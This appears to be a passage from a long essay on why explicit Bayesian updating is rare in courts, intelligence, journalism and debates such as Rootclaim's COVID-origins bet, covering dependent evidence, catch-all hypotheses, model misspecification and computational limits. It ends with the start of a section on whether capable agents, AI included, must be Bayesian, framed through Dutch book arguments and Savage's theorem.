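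The jury convicted Adams. In *Regina v Adams* (1996), the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal and ordered a retrial, but it strongly objected to the use of Bayes' theorem. It held that jurors should weigh evidence together, using their common sense and knowledge of the world, and that a formula would draw them into unnecessary theory. The court also questioned how twelve people could use one formula. Jurors might broadly agree on how convincing an alibi was and still choose different figures for it, and an average of those figures might not represent any juror's view.

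At the retrial the defence presented the Bayesian approach again, and the second jury also convicted. In October 1997 the court, headed by Lord Bingham, dismissed Adams's second appeal and called such evidence "a recipe for confusion, misunderstanding and misjudgment". LCCSA's *R v Denis Adams (No.2)* (1997), a solicitors' association's note on the ruling, summarises it as keeping complex theorems out of straightforward rape cases. In a passage quoted by The Forensic Institute, the court said it had no reason to doubt that the approach was sound "in some circumstances", but it had the gravest reservations about using it with juries.

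Aitken and Taroni, who favour presenting evidence as likelihood ratios, call the court's attitude "reflex defensiveness". They reply that jurors in DNA cases already have to handle probabilities and often misunderstand them. In one of their examples, a rapist has left traces that show he was a miner, in a town with 200 miners and 19,800 other men who could have committed the crime. About 1% of innocent men would match the traces, but on this evidence alone a miner on trial has a 0.5% chance of being guilty. Lawyers call mistaking the 1% for his chance of innocence the prosecutor's fallacy, and the Court of Appeal itself condemned it in Adams's case. Mandel's lesson reduced the same mistake among intelligence trainees.

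The probability used for a DNA match depends on what the defence claims. After a murder in New Zealand, a witness saw a man of Maori appearance running from the scene, and police arrested a Maori man. If he says the witness saw someone else, then on his account the murderer was probably still Maori, so an expert should ask how common the DNA profile is among Maori. If he admits that he ran away but denies the killing, nothing is known about the murderer's ethnicity, so the expert should ask how common the profile is in the whole population.

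This is a convincing case for teaching lawyers and jurors to interpret DNA evidence, for which laboratories can collect frequencies, but it is less convincing for the other rows of the table. Nobody had counted how often victims fail to identify guilty men in circumstances like these, and if the jury had used 30% and 70% instead of 10% and 90%, the final answer would have been 96% rather than 85%. The court preferred that jurors use common sense, but they would still have to combine a figure of 1 in 20 million with an alibi, and experiments give little reason to expect that they would do it well.

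### The Rootclaim debate

Rootclaim, a project founded by the Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf, publishes Bayesian calculations on disputed questions. Its analysis of COVID-19 concluded that the virus had probably leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on any of Rootclaim's conclusions, and Peter Miller, a programmer who thought the virus had a natural origin, took the bet. Alexander's *Practically-A-Book Review* gives the fullest account of the debate that followed. Alexander held the stakes for a $1,000 fee, and his confidence in a natural origin rose from near 50% before the debate to 90% after it.

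The two sides agreed on two judges, Will van Treuren, who had a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician who had worked on viruses. Each received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. The debate had three video sessions, on the early spread of the disease, the virus's genes and how to combine the evidence. In each session both sides argued for an hour and a half and then answered questions for three hours. Yuri Deigin, a biotechnology entrepreneur, took Wilf's place in the session on genetics. Both judges could have declared a draw, but each separately decided for Miller.

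The earliest confirmed patients included several vendors at Wuhan's Huanan seafood market, where some stalls sold wild animals. Miller reasoned that about one in 10,000 people in Wuhan worked as vendors there, so if the virus had leaked from a laboratory and spread through the city, the chance that the first known case would be one of them was about 1 in 10,000. He estimated about a 40% chance that a natural outbreak in Wuhan would begin at that market, because it had 7 of the city's 17 wildlife shops. Dividing 40% by 1 in 10,000 gives a likelihood ratio of 4,000 in favour of a natural origin.

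Wilf thought the market was nothing like a random place. It was crowded and indoors, the same people returned every day, and other seafood markets had early clusters in later outbreaks. (Miller blamed those on infected frozen goods.) After the debate Wilf argued that a leaked virus had at least a 1% chance of first appearing there. He gave a natural virus less than a 3% chance, because earlier spillovers of the SARS virus had mostly involved restaurants and other food handlers. On those figures the market hardly matters. Alexander compared the ratios that six people gave it:

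| Person | Times more probable with a natural origin |
|---|---|
| Miller | 4,000 |
| Stansifer (judge) | 2,000 |
| Van Treuren (judge) | 1,000 |
| Alexander | 500 |
| Daniel Filan (outside viewer) | about 330 |
| Wilf | 2 |

All six had heard the same facts about the market and differed mainly in how far they trusted the reasoning behind the figure of 1 in 10,000. Suppose someone accepts Miller's reasoning but allows a 1% chance that it is wrong, in which case a leak would have had a 10% chance of showing up at the market first. Her overall probability of a leak showing up there first rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. If she allows a 10% chance that the reasoning is wrong, it rises to about 1 in 100, which is Wilf's figure.

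Wilf illustrated the point with DNA evidence. Only one person in a billion may share a profile, but laboratories make mistakes more often than that. If a laboratory had a 1 in 100,000 chance of wrongly reporting a match, the DNA in Adams's case would have had a likelihood ratio of about 100,000 instead of 20 million. The same calculation would have given a 3% chance of guilt.

Too much caution can also produce errors. Alexander imagines someone who lists 100 far-fetched reasons why the sun might not rise tomorrow and, out of humility, gives each only a 99% chance of being false, which leaves a 36% chance of a sunrise. Neither Wilf nor Alexander has a rule for how much doubt to add, and the amount can affect the result more than the evidence does.

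Small differences also grow when people multiply them, and the six totals Alexander compared spanned 23 orders of magnitude. Much of that range came from a slide on which Miller multiplied about twenty factors to get absurdly long odds. In *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, Alexander wrote that Miller had since convinced him the odds were "100% trolling". Without Miller's total, the range was about seven orders of magnitude. Among the four people who had not debated, it was still a factor of 50, enough to turn an 80% probability into less than 20%.

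In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* (Wilf, 2024), Wilf blamed his loss on this difference in style. He had kept his own ratios moderate to allow for error, and he believed the judges had in effect averaged them with Miller's extreme ones. For one unusual feature of the virus's genome, he said he could have put the odds against a natural origin at a million to one, but had used 20 to one. The judges denied that the calculations had decided the result. Stansifer wrote 30,000 words on the evidence before adding a calculation he was not convinced was appropriate. Van Treuren reasoned both intuitively and formally, and was relieved when the two methods agreed. He thought Bayesian methods "maximize legibility, not objectivity", because people can hide their intuitions in the choice of evidence and numbers.

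Outside readers disagreed too. Weissman, in *Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, disputed Alexander's treatment of the genetic evidence, and his own Bayesian analysis favoured a laboratory leak. The economist Andrew Levin multiplied four ratios and got 14,900 to 1 for a leak. The statistician Andrew Gelman was asked whether Levin's analysis was sound and said he didn't know. In *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis of the origins of covid?*, Gelman (2025) was less worried about the priors than about the likelihoods, because it was unclear what should count as data and because "lab leak" covers several different stories. Researchers might have collected a natural virus and let it escape unchanged, or they might have modified it first, and the same feature of the genome would have a different probability in each case.

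Wilf did not change his mind, and Rootclaim's next analysis gave a leak an even higher probability. Alexander suggested that a better test than another debate would be for Wilf to train five people in his method and see whether they independently reached the same answers to hard questions. They might all agree and still be wrong, but if their answers differed by several orders of magnitude, nobody could rely on any single answer.

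### When people accepted the answer

| Case | Source of the likelihoods | Complete list of hypotheses? | Similar cases | Feedback | Who had to accept the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 447 | Sensor performance, crash records, judgement | Yes, all points in a circle | Few such crashes, many sea searches | Each search succeeds or fails | The agency that commissioned it |
| Drug trials | Patients' results | Yes, all possible response rates | Many trials | Later trials and patients | The regulator |
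| Election models | Past polls and results | Nearly, the candidates | Regular elections | On a known date | Nobody |
| R v Adams | DNA frequencies, otherwise guesses | Only by lumping all other suspects together | Many DNA tests, few for the other evidence | Almost none | Twelve jurors and the appeal judges |
| Rootclaim | Mostly judgement | No, each side covers many stories | Very few pandemics | None so far | Two judges, then the public |

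Drug trials, elections and computer-aided diagnosis all have long records of similar cases. The search for Flight 447 had far fewer to draw on, so a large set of past cases can't be essential to explicit calculation. *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) argues that nobody could reasonably have drawn the probability map without subjective probabilities, even with the nine earlier accidents.

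The searchers also had the advantage of knowing that the wreck was somewhere in the circle, whereas nobody could list every way a virus might reach a city. They needed the map only to decide where to look next. If they chose the wrong place, they would find nothing, lower its probability and move on. A jury has to reach a verdict, and it rarely learns afterwards whether the verdict was right. Rough likelihoods are much less dangerous in a search, where a mistake wastes a week, than in a trial, where it can send an innocent man to prison.

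The cases also support more than one explanation of why formal updating is rare. The Court of Appeal objected that weighing evidence is the jury's job, and better likelihoods for the alibi would not have removed that objection. In the Rootclaim debate, both debaters were willing to calculate and the judges tried it too, but they did not agree on the inputs. In drug trials, the inputs were available, but companies were waiting for clearer rules.

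### The cases nobody hears about

All five cases are famous or easy to find, which makes them a poor sample of attempts to use Bayes' theorem. Analysts wrote up Flight 447 because the search succeeded. Australian defence scientists also used Bayesian methods to map where Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 had probably crashed, but the underwater search that relied on their work ended in January 2017 without finding the plane. The sample also leaves out searches that were too easy to need Bayesian analysis. According to the reply to Welsh, if Flight 447's beacons had worked, the ships would very probably have heard them, and nobody would have asked for a Bayesian analysis.

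Selection can also make the method look worse than it is. The Adams case became well known because the defence's use of the theorem led to two appeals. When an expert explains a likelihood ratio and nobody objects, no appeal court writes about it. The Rootclaim debate attracted attention partly because it involved a large bet on a bitter public dispute. People whose calculations agree have no reason to debate.

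The US Coast Guard's records would make a fairer sample. The Coast Guard uses a Bayesian program every day to plan searches for missing people and boats, and a modified version of that program produced the map for Flight 447. Researchers could compare how long all the Coast Guard's searches took over several years, including the failures, with how long similar searches took when planned by other methods.

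## Why exact updating is hard outside well-defined problems

The people searching for Flight 447 knew that the wreck lay somewhere inside a circle and roughly how often sonar misses a wreck. Analysts and reporters seldom have a complete list of possibilities or a good idea of how their evidence came about. Statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have described difficulties with exact updating under those conditions. Some come from the calculation itself, but others would affect anyone reasoning from the same evidence.

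### Ten reports or one

Suppose an analyst gives an attack a 1% probability, or odds of 1 to 99, and then receives ten reports that an attack is coming. Each report is twice as likely if an attack is coming as if it isn't. If the reports are conditionally independent, together they multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the probability rises to 91%. If nine of them copy the tenth, together they only double the odds, and the probability rises to 2%.

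An analyst with ten matching reports of a coming attack usually doesn't know whether the sources copied one another, but she can include that uncertainty in her model. Suppose each source would report an attack with 80% probability if one were coming and 40% if not. If she allows a 1% chance that all ten repeat a single source, her estimated probability of an attack falls from 91% to 22%. If she allows a 10% chance, it falls to 4%. The drop is steep because, if no attack is coming, ten independent sources would all report one only about once in 10,000 times, so copying is by far the most likely explanation for the matching reports.

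This is a simple hierarchical model, which puts probabilities on the assumptions of another model. But her answer now depends heavily on whether she sets the probability of copying at 1% or 10%, and she probably can't tell which number better matches her suspicion.

Sources can also partly overlap. To allow for every pattern of dependence among ten yes-or-no items, she would need 1,023 probabilities under each hypothesis instead of ten. A Bayesian network reduces the number by recording only the direct links between items. If each item depends directly on at most one other, 19 probabilities per hypothesis are enough, although she still has to decide which links to leave out.

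Dependence between reports is a problem for every method. A reader who finds ten matching reports convincing makes the same mistake as an analyst who multiplies their likelihood ratios, because both treat the reports as independent. But the calculation can make the mistake bigger. The typical participant in the experiments Benjamin pooled gave evidence so little weight that these ten reports would have moved him from 1% to only about 12%, which would limit his error if the reports were copies.

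### The probability of "something else"

A ministry's computers fail just before an election. Investigators give an accident a 90% probability and a foreign attack 9%, which leaves 1% for a catch-all hypothesis, "something else". They then discover that the failure erased the records of only one department. They think this detail had a probability of 1 in 1,000 if the failure was an accident and 2 in 1,000 if it was an attack. To update all three probabilities, they also need its probability under "something else", which is a weighted sum:

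P(E | something else) = P(E | H₁) × P(H₁ | something else) + P(E | H₂) × P(H₂ | something else) + …

Here H₁, H₂ and so on are the explanations that nobody has listed. The investigators can't fill in any term without naming an explanation, and once they name it, it is no longer part of "something else". If they guess that the sum is 1 in 1,000, the probability of "something else" stays at about 1%. If they guess 50%, perhaps because a dishonest official in that department would have erased exactly those records, the probability rises to 82%.

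The statistician George Barnard put this objection to Leonard Savage, a founder of Bayesian decision theory, in a discussion published in 1962 and reprinted in *The “catch-all” factor* (Barnard, 2015). Savage replied that anyone can complete a list by adding "something else". He admitted that the probability of the data under this catch-all would be "particularly vague", but thought the approach would work as long as the catch-all was improbable. Barnard then asked how probable it was that a penny would come up heads, given "something else".

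Fitelson and Thomason (2008) used an imaginary urn in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories* to show that a low prior doesn't make the catch-all safe to ignore. The urn holds a million billion balls, and coin tosses determined how someone filled it. Theory A has a 50% probability, theory B has 25%, and the probability keeps halving down to theory Z, at about 1 in 67 million. Under each theory from A to Y, one ball has a Z on it and all the others have that theory's own letter. Under theory Z, every ball has a Z.

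Someone draws a ball, and it is a Z. A calculation that leaves out the last three theories, whose combined probability is about 1 in 10 million, still gives theory A 50%. With theory Z included, the probability of A collapses to about 1 in 30 million. (The paper prints a figure ten times higher, but its own inputs give this one.)

Fitelson and Thomason say that ignoring unlikely theories is safe if at least one theory in the calculation makes the evidence reasonably probable. If an accident had a 50% chance of erasing just those records, the probability of "something else" could not rise above about 2%, however well it fitted the evidence. The catch-all therefore matters most when the evidence is surprising under every listed explanation, which is also when investigators most need help.

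Investigators can avoid the problem by comparing only the explanations they have listed. The erased records double the odds of an attack relative to an accident, whatever the catch-all contains. Dennis Lindley, another Bayesian at the 1962 discussion, defended this approach by arguing that all probabilities are conditional on something. Barnard answered that a probability of one third calculated from one list isn't comparable with one third calculated from another. The statistician Egon Pearson suggested that Bayesians know their probabilities are conditional at the start, but "when you come to the answer you forget about it". An official might read that the chance of an attack is 17% without learning that the investigators had considered only attacks and accidents.

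The missing likelihood is therefore a much bigger problem for a final probability than for a likelihood ratio between two named explanations. It is no easier to estimate informally, and a reporter who picks the best explanation she has thought of is also ignoring any she hasn't.

### Small worlds

Savage did not think people could apply his theory to everything. He summed up his approach as "Look before you leap" and the opposing one as "You can cross that bridge when you come to it." His son quotes him in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020) as warning that following the first proverb strictly is so demanding that it is "utterly beyond our power to plan a picnic" that way.

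In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), the economist Ken Binmore reads Savage as describing a person who starts with gut feelings about what is probable. She imagines each report she might receive later, asks what she would then believe, and adjusts her feelings until all the answers are consistent. She has a prior worth updating only after this. She can finish the process in a small world, such as a card game. But thirty yes-or-no reports have more than a billion possible combinations, and in what Binmore calls a large world she can't even list the reports.

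Binmore thinks a person would be foolish not to think again when something happens whose implications she never explored, and she may then reach a conclusion that her old probabilities don't imply. He points out that nobody would say Isaac Newton should have considered whether speeds close to that of light add up in the ordinary way.

Even routine forecasting may not be a well-defined problem. In *The diachronic Bayesian* (Vovk, 2024), a weather forecaster starts with joint probabilities for rain or no rain on each of the coming days. He can revise them by conditioning once he sees whether it rained on the first day. But by the next morning he also has readings from weather stations around the world, which his model doesn't include. He could build a bigger model, but it couldn't cover everything he might learn.

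### Possibilities that were not in the model

Conditioning redistributes probability among possibilities already in the model. If a hypothesis has a probability of zero, multiplying by a likelihood ratio leaves it at zero, and if nobody has thought of the hypothesis, it has no probability to multiply. In the tribes experiment, no number of clues could have led an analyst to a fifth tribe by conditioning.

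Philosophers have tried to extend the rules of Bayesian updating to cover new ideas. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson imagines someone with a wrapped book who has never heard of short stories. Suppose she gives a 60% probability to a novel, 30% to a collection of poems and 10% to a catch-all, "anything else". When she learns that short stories exist, she could split the 10%, giving 6% to short stories and leaving 4% for anything else. De Canson argues that orthodox Bayesianism can represent all new ideas as finer divisions of possibilities the person already allowed for, and that critics have been wrong to dismiss the catch-all as defective.

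In the example, novels remain twice as probable as poems. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø generalized this into a rule called "Reverse Bayesianism", which holds that becoming aware of something new should not change the relative probabilities of the old possibilities. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson accept the rule for some cases but deny that rationality always requires it.

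This rule has exceptions. Suppose the parcel is thin, and the only poetry books she knows about are thick collected editions. When she learns that poets also publish pamphlets, she should think poems more probable relative to novels. Schipper (2025) shows that even a slight lack of confidence in one's prior can break the rule. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, proposes that people first revise their list of possibilities and only then decide how to spread their probabilities over it.

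De Canson's reply is a good defence of Bayesianism as a way to represent beliefs, but it gives less help to an investigator deciding whether a new explanation deserves a probability of 6% or 0.6%. Past surprises might help a little. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models someone who accepts that her list of causal models may be incomplete and estimates how likely each action is to produce a surprise. An agency could do something similar by recording how often the true explanation was missing from its lists. If it was missing in 5 of 50 old cases, 10% would be a reasonable prior for the catch-all, although the agency would still lack a likelihood for it.

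### Evidence that is older than the theory

The thin parcel was nothing new, but it became evidence for poems once its owner learned about pamphlets. The philosopher Clark Glymour thought that Bayesians could not explain such cases. Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, used the example of Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun shifts a little faster than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had known about the discrepancy for more than half a century when Albert Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity explained it, and physicists found this very persuasive. But a fact that everyone already accepts has a probability of 1, with or without the new theory, so Bayes' theorem gives

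P(theory | fact) = P(theory) × 1 / 1 = P(theory)

and the fact provides no support at all.

Glymour argued that the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit did not become known at any single moment, so a physicist could not simply use the probability it had before then. Urbain Le Verrier calculated the discrepancy in the middle of the nineteenth century, Simon Newcomb got a substantially higher figure around 1890, and Eric Doolittle confirmed Newcomb's result by a different method in 1912. Confidence in it had grown over decades, so a physicist in 1915 would not have known how far back to go to find the earlier probability.

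Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, thinks the problem can be solved straightforwardly by judging the likelihoods as if the fact were not yet known. Mercury's observed motion was certain if general relativity was true and extremely improbable under the only rival theory, so the likelihood ratio is huge. Jefferys (2003), in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, goes further and says Glymour made an elementary error. Demski, in *Problem of Old Evidence*, describes the usual Bayesian solution as pretending that every hypothesis had been there from the start.

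This deals with the mathematical objection, but it takes work, because an analyst who thinks of a new explanation has to go back through the whole file and estimate how probable each item would have been under it. Suppose she gives the explanation a prior probability of 1%, and the file holds ten independent items that are each twice as probable under it as under its rivals. Its probability should then rise to 91%, but if she updates only on evidence that arrives from now on, she will leave it at 1% until something new comes in.

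Someone who updates formally also has to be careful with facts that suggested the explanation in the first place, because almost anyone can invent an explanation to fit facts they already have. Howson notes that Einstein, by contrast, had not used Mercury's motion to construct general relativity. Someone who reasons informally also has to reread the evidence and resist favoring her own explanation, but she doesn't have to estimate a new likelihood for every item.

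### When every hypothesis is wrong

Statistical models simplify, so in practice every hypothesis on the list may be false. Andrew Gelman, the statistician who could not judge the lab-leak calculation, believes that this is always so in social science. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, explain where the posterior goes as data accumulate. After n observations, the weight of a hypothesis H is roughly

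prior × e^(−n × [d(H) − d*])

where d(H) measures how badly H fits the data on average, and d* is the value for the hypothesis on the list that fits best. (The measure is the average logarithm of how many times more probable each observation is under the true process than under H.) Every hypothesis that fits worse than the best one loses weight exponentially, so the posterior concentrates on the best available approximation, however poor it is.

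Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but an observer considers only two hypotheses, that it is fair and that it lands heads 80% of the time. The value of d is about 0.02 for the first hypothesis and 0.10 for the second. If she starts at even odds and sees 60 heads in 100 tosses, she will be 99.98% sure that the coin is fair, and more tosses will make her surer.

If two false hypotheses fit equally well, the posterior may never settle. Suppose the coin is fair, but she considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads 40% of the time and that it lands heads 60% of the time. After 400 tosses, a lead of 20 for either heads or tails would be quite normal, and would give odds of about 3,300 to 1 in favor of one of the wrong hypotheses. After more tosses, she may become just as sure of the other.

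Gelman and Shalizi's remedy is to simulate new data from the fitted model and check whether they resemble the real data. A fair coin gives 60 or more heads in 100 tosses only about 3% of the time, and it practically never gives 600 or more in 1,000. The check can therefore show that the fair-coin hypothesis fits the data poorly even while its posterior probability approaches 100%, and nobody needs to have thought of a better hypothesis first.

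Gelman and his colleagues used such checks when they modelled how income affects voting in the American states. Their first model let some states be more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect in all of them. Graphs of the survey answers didn't match the model's curves, so they let the effect vary by state and found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. The improved model was hierarchical, which let them estimate the pattern even in states where few people had answered the survey. They used Bayesian inference to fit the models but never calculated the probability that either was true, and after the 2008 election they had to expand the model again.

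Checks like these have limits. According to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), Gelman acknowledges that his philosophy is underdeveloped. A bad fit also doesn't show which assumption to change. Detecting one takes plenty of data, so it is easier with thousands of survey answers than with a handful of reports about one possible war. Still, the coin example shows that updating alone can't reveal when every hypothesis on a list is bad, because posterior probabilities only rank them against each other.

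### How much computing it takes

A computer can multiply ten likelihood ratios instantly, but exact updating across a large network of related events can be infeasible. A hundred yes-or-no variables have about 10³⁰ possible combinations, and a machine that checked a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

Better algorithms avoid most of that work in some networks, but apparently not in all. In 1990 the computer scientist Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, so a method that solved every case quickly could also be used to solve a large class of other problems quickly. Nobody has found a fast general method for those problems, and most experts think none exists.

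Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is also NP-hard if the answer must be guaranteed to fall within any fixed margin smaller than 50 percentage points. Always answering 50% gets within 50 points, so in the worst case it is hard to guarantee anything more accurate than that. CNRS's *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference* lists both results and concludes that the only solution is to simplify the problem, for example by sampling.

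Both proofs concern the worst case over all possible networks. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* points out that some kinds of network take much less time. If each of the hundred variables depends only on the one before it, a few hundred multiplications are enough. Sampling, which draws random examples from the posterior instead of calculating all of it, also often works well where nobody can guarantee that it will. Gelman and Shalizi credit the spread of Bayesian statistics to such methods.

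The hardness results do little to explain why analysts don't calculate probabilities, because the CIA's trials used a few dozen items at most and two or three hypotheses, which even the computers of the time could handle. The results also give no reason to prefer intuition, since a person who always found the right probability quickly would have to solve the same hard problems in her head.

Limited computing power makes it reasonable to depart from the textbook rule in one way, by changing a probability without new evidence. Conditioning changes a probability only when new evidence arrives, and the philosopher Ian Hacking objected in 1967 that this leaves out the time and effort that thinking takes. Vovk adds that a forecaster with limited computing power may keep working on old information and arrive at new probabilities overnight without learning anything new about the world.

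### Reports of unknown origin

To calculate a likelihood, a person needs some idea of how the evidence came about. In *Inertial Updating with General Information*, Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2026) consider a doctor choosing a treatment. An AI system tells her that 80% of similar patients improved partly or completely. To apply Bayes' theorem, she would need to know how likely the system was to produce this statement rather than another if her patient was going to improve, and how likely it was if he wasn't. She has no idea what these probabilities are, so she can't apply the theorem.

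They propose that she should instead change her beliefs as little as possible while accepting the information. Suppose she had put the probability of no improvement at 40%, partial improvement at 40% and complete improvement at 20%. If she trusts the system fully, she raises the total for the two kinds of improvement to 80% and keeps their ratio the same, which gives 20%, 53% and 27%. If she trusts it only halfway, she can stop midway, at 30%, 47% and 23%.

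However, "as little as possible" can mean different things. If the system's statement is only that one outcome is at least twice as likely as another, two people with the same prior may each follow a rule that counts as Bayesian in this framework and reach different probabilities. A stricter Bayesian would tell the doctor to collect the system's past statements and check how the patients fared. That is good advice if the records exist, since they would supply the missing likelihoods.

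A track record is less useful when a source may be lying, because a liar can build up a good record to exploit it. Suppose an analyst gives an attack a 10% probability. An honest agent would report preparations with 60% probability if an attack were coming and 6% if not, so his report has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises her estimate to 53%. But the other side may control the agent, in which case he would always report preparations when no attack was coming and never when one was. If she allows a 20% chance of this, the same report raises her estimate to only 18%, and if she allows a 50% chance, it lowers her estimate to 6%.

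An adversary who expects an analyst to distrust a source may have him tell the truth so that she disbelieves it. Game theorists can analyse such bluffing when they know each player's options, and Binmore has no objection to Bayesian methods there, since a game is a small world almost by definition. An intelligence agency, however, doesn't know the rules its opponent is playing by. A deceiver can just as easily fool someone who never calculates, but calculating at least shows an analyst how much depends on whether she trusts the source.

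### Ranges instead of single numbers

Someone who can't choose between two inputs can calculate with both. In imprecise or robust probability, she keeps a set of priors and likelihoods, updates with each combination, and reports the range of posteriors. If her prior lies between 1% and 5%, and a report's likelihood ratio lies between 1.5 and 3, her posterior lies between about 1.5% and 14%.

For the ten reports of an attack, the range would run from 2% to 91%. Whether such a wide range is useful depends on the decision. If a cheap precaution is worthwhile at any probability above 1%, she can recommend it without settling where the reports came from. If the only option is a costly mobilisation that makes sense above 50%, the range falls on both sides of that threshold, so she should first find out whether the sources copied one another.

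Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, describe the kind of problem for which a single prior is least convincing. A company wants to know how likely its new security system is to fail. It has no record of failures, and it will change the system after any breach, so the old estimate will no longer apply. The estimate depends almost entirely on expert opinion, and experts tend to be overconfident. In some studies, as few as 65% of their "95%" ranges contained the true value.

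Using a range of probabilities instead of a single number still requires judgement. Howson objects that a range with sharp ends can also be too precise, since someone who can't defend 3% may not be able to defend "1% to 5%" either. A range can also be too wide to learn from. Someone who allows every prior from 0% to 100% will still have a range of 0% to 100% after any evidence short of proof. Some philosophers have suggested giving an indefinite probability to the catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the listed explanations is true. This avoids unjustified precision, but it makes the probabilities of the listed explanations indefinite too.

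### What informal reasoning avoids

An analyst who writes a narrative instead of calculating still has to judge whether her sources overlap, what explanations she has missed and whether someone is lying to her, so these difficulties are not a good reason to prefer intuition. Her readers may also find mistakes in these judgments harder to spot than if she had written down her numbers.

Without the calculation, she doesn't have to invent a likelihood for every item before reaching any conclusion, or re-estimate them all when she thinks of a new explanation. She can also write that a detail fits none of the explanations and leave the question open, whereas posterior probabilities have to add up to 100% over whatever list she began with.

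People don't always use this freedom. The CIA analyst who sorted the Iraqi evidence expecting to find weapons wasn't bound by a formula and could have asked whether the whole picture was wrong. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who reason informally notice a missing explanation more often than people who calculate and then check their model.

These difficulties explain the rarity of formal updating best in intelligence and journalism, where the list of possible explanations is open-ended and sources may deceive. They explain it much less well among evaluators of school programmes, who randomise the pupils themselves, know how chance affects their estimates and can include every possible effect size in the model.

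## Whether capable agents must be Bayesian

Most people in high-stakes professions make decisions without calculating probabilities, but some researchers expect advanced AI systems to become Bayesian. They claim that agents, as they become more capable, will hold coherent probabilities and revise them by Bayes' theorem, or at least behave as if they did. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a company or a computer program.

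These researchers rely on theorems that statisticians and philosophers proved for other purposes. Some concern what an agent believes at one moment. Others concern how its beliefs change or how it acts, and they need different assumptions.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable individually but that together lose it money whatever happens. The person who was 75% sure of a claim and 30% sure of its opposite lost $5 this way. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky 2017), an introduction by a writer on AI risk, shows that a bettor can also exploit mismatched conditional probabilities.

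Troops on a border can illustrate his prices. An agent will buy or sell three tickets, each paying $1 if it wins. The first, on the troops moving, costs 60 cents. The second, on an invasion if they move, costs 70 cents and is refunded if they stay. The third, on their moving and invading, costs 20 cents. The third ticket is too cheap, because multiplying the first two prices gives 42 cents. A bettor therefore sells the agent the first two tickets and buys the third from it.

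| Agent's gain or loss, in cents | Troops stay | Troops move, no invasion | Troops move and invade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys ticket on movement | −60 | +40 | +40 |
| Buys conditional ticket on invasion | 0 | −70 | +30 |
| Sells ticket on both | +20 | +20 | −80 |
| Total | −40 | −10 | −10 |

Suppose an agent sets prices for three bets that each pay $1 if won: one on A, one on B that is refunded if A is false, and one on both A and B. Nobody can combine these bets into a Dutch book, which guarantees the agent a loss, if the third price equals the product of the first two. This is the rule for conditional probability, from which Bayes' theorem follows.

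The Dutch book argument works only if the agent buys and sells bets at prices equal to its probabilities. Yudkowsky admits that real traders shouldn't buy and sell at the same price, because whoever wants to bet against them may know something they don't. He treats Dutch books as shorthand for longer arguments that assume only that the agent prefers more of something to less.

The agent also makes all three trades before anyone knows whether the troops will move, so the book constrains today's price for a conditional bet but not what the agent will believe tomorrow. The philosopher David Lewis gave a separate argument for constraining tomorrow's beliefs.

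Suppose the agent has repaired its prices and now gives a 60% chance that the troops will move and a 70% chance of an invasion if they do. But it plans to lower that second figure to 50% once the troops move. The bettor sells it the conditional ticket for 70 cents and, for another 12 cents, a ticket that pays 20 cents if the troops move. If they stay, the agent gets its 70 cents back and loses the 12. If they move, the bettor buys back the conditional ticket at the agent's new price of 50 cents. The agent loses 20 cents on that ticket and gains 8 on the other, so it again loses 12 cents overall.

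To do this, the bettor has to know the agent's plan, so the trick fails if the agent changes its mind in ways nobody could foresee. Vovk proved more generally that when forecasters may learn things the bets don't cover, any sequence of their forecasts could have come from perfect conditioning on some evidence, as long as they never gave a possible outcome zero probability. A sceptic who bets against bad forecasts can still turn a small stake into a large sum, but the profit is never certain. Lewis's argument therefore gives agents a good reason not to plan to depart from Bayes' theorem, but it is a poor way to show that somebody has done so.

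### Choices that imply a prior

Dutch book arguments start with an agent that already has probabilities, whereas Leonard Savage's theorem starts only with the agent's choices. An act is anything that leads to a definite outcome in each possible state of the world. The theorem assumes that the agent can rank any two acts and that its rankings satisfy several axioms. One of them, the sure-thing principle, is that if two acts have the same outcome in some state, that outcome makes no difference to which act the agent prefers.

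Savage proved that such an agent ranks acts as if it had a single set of probabilities P and a scale of values U. In the simplest case, it prefers act f to act g exactly when

Σ P(s) × U(f(s)) > Σ P(s) × U(g(s))

where s runs over the possible states. An observer can work out the probabilities from the choices. If the agent would rather win $100 in the event of an invasion than win $100 if a fair coin lands heads, it treats an invasion as more than 50% probable.

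People often break the sure-thing principle. Yudkowsky uses a version of a famous experiment in which most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first one preceded by a coin toss in which heads wins nothing. Someone with both preferences will pay a penny before the toss to switch from the $1 million option to the $5 million gamble, and another penny to switch back if the coin lands tails.

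The lost pennies are Yudkowsky's addition. Savage's theorem describes agents that satisfy the axioms and contains nothing about what happens to the rest.

The statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem does deal with bad results. It concerns policies, which are rules for what to do after each possible observation. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. Under certain technical conditions, every policy that no other policy dominates is the best policy for a Bayesian with some prior.

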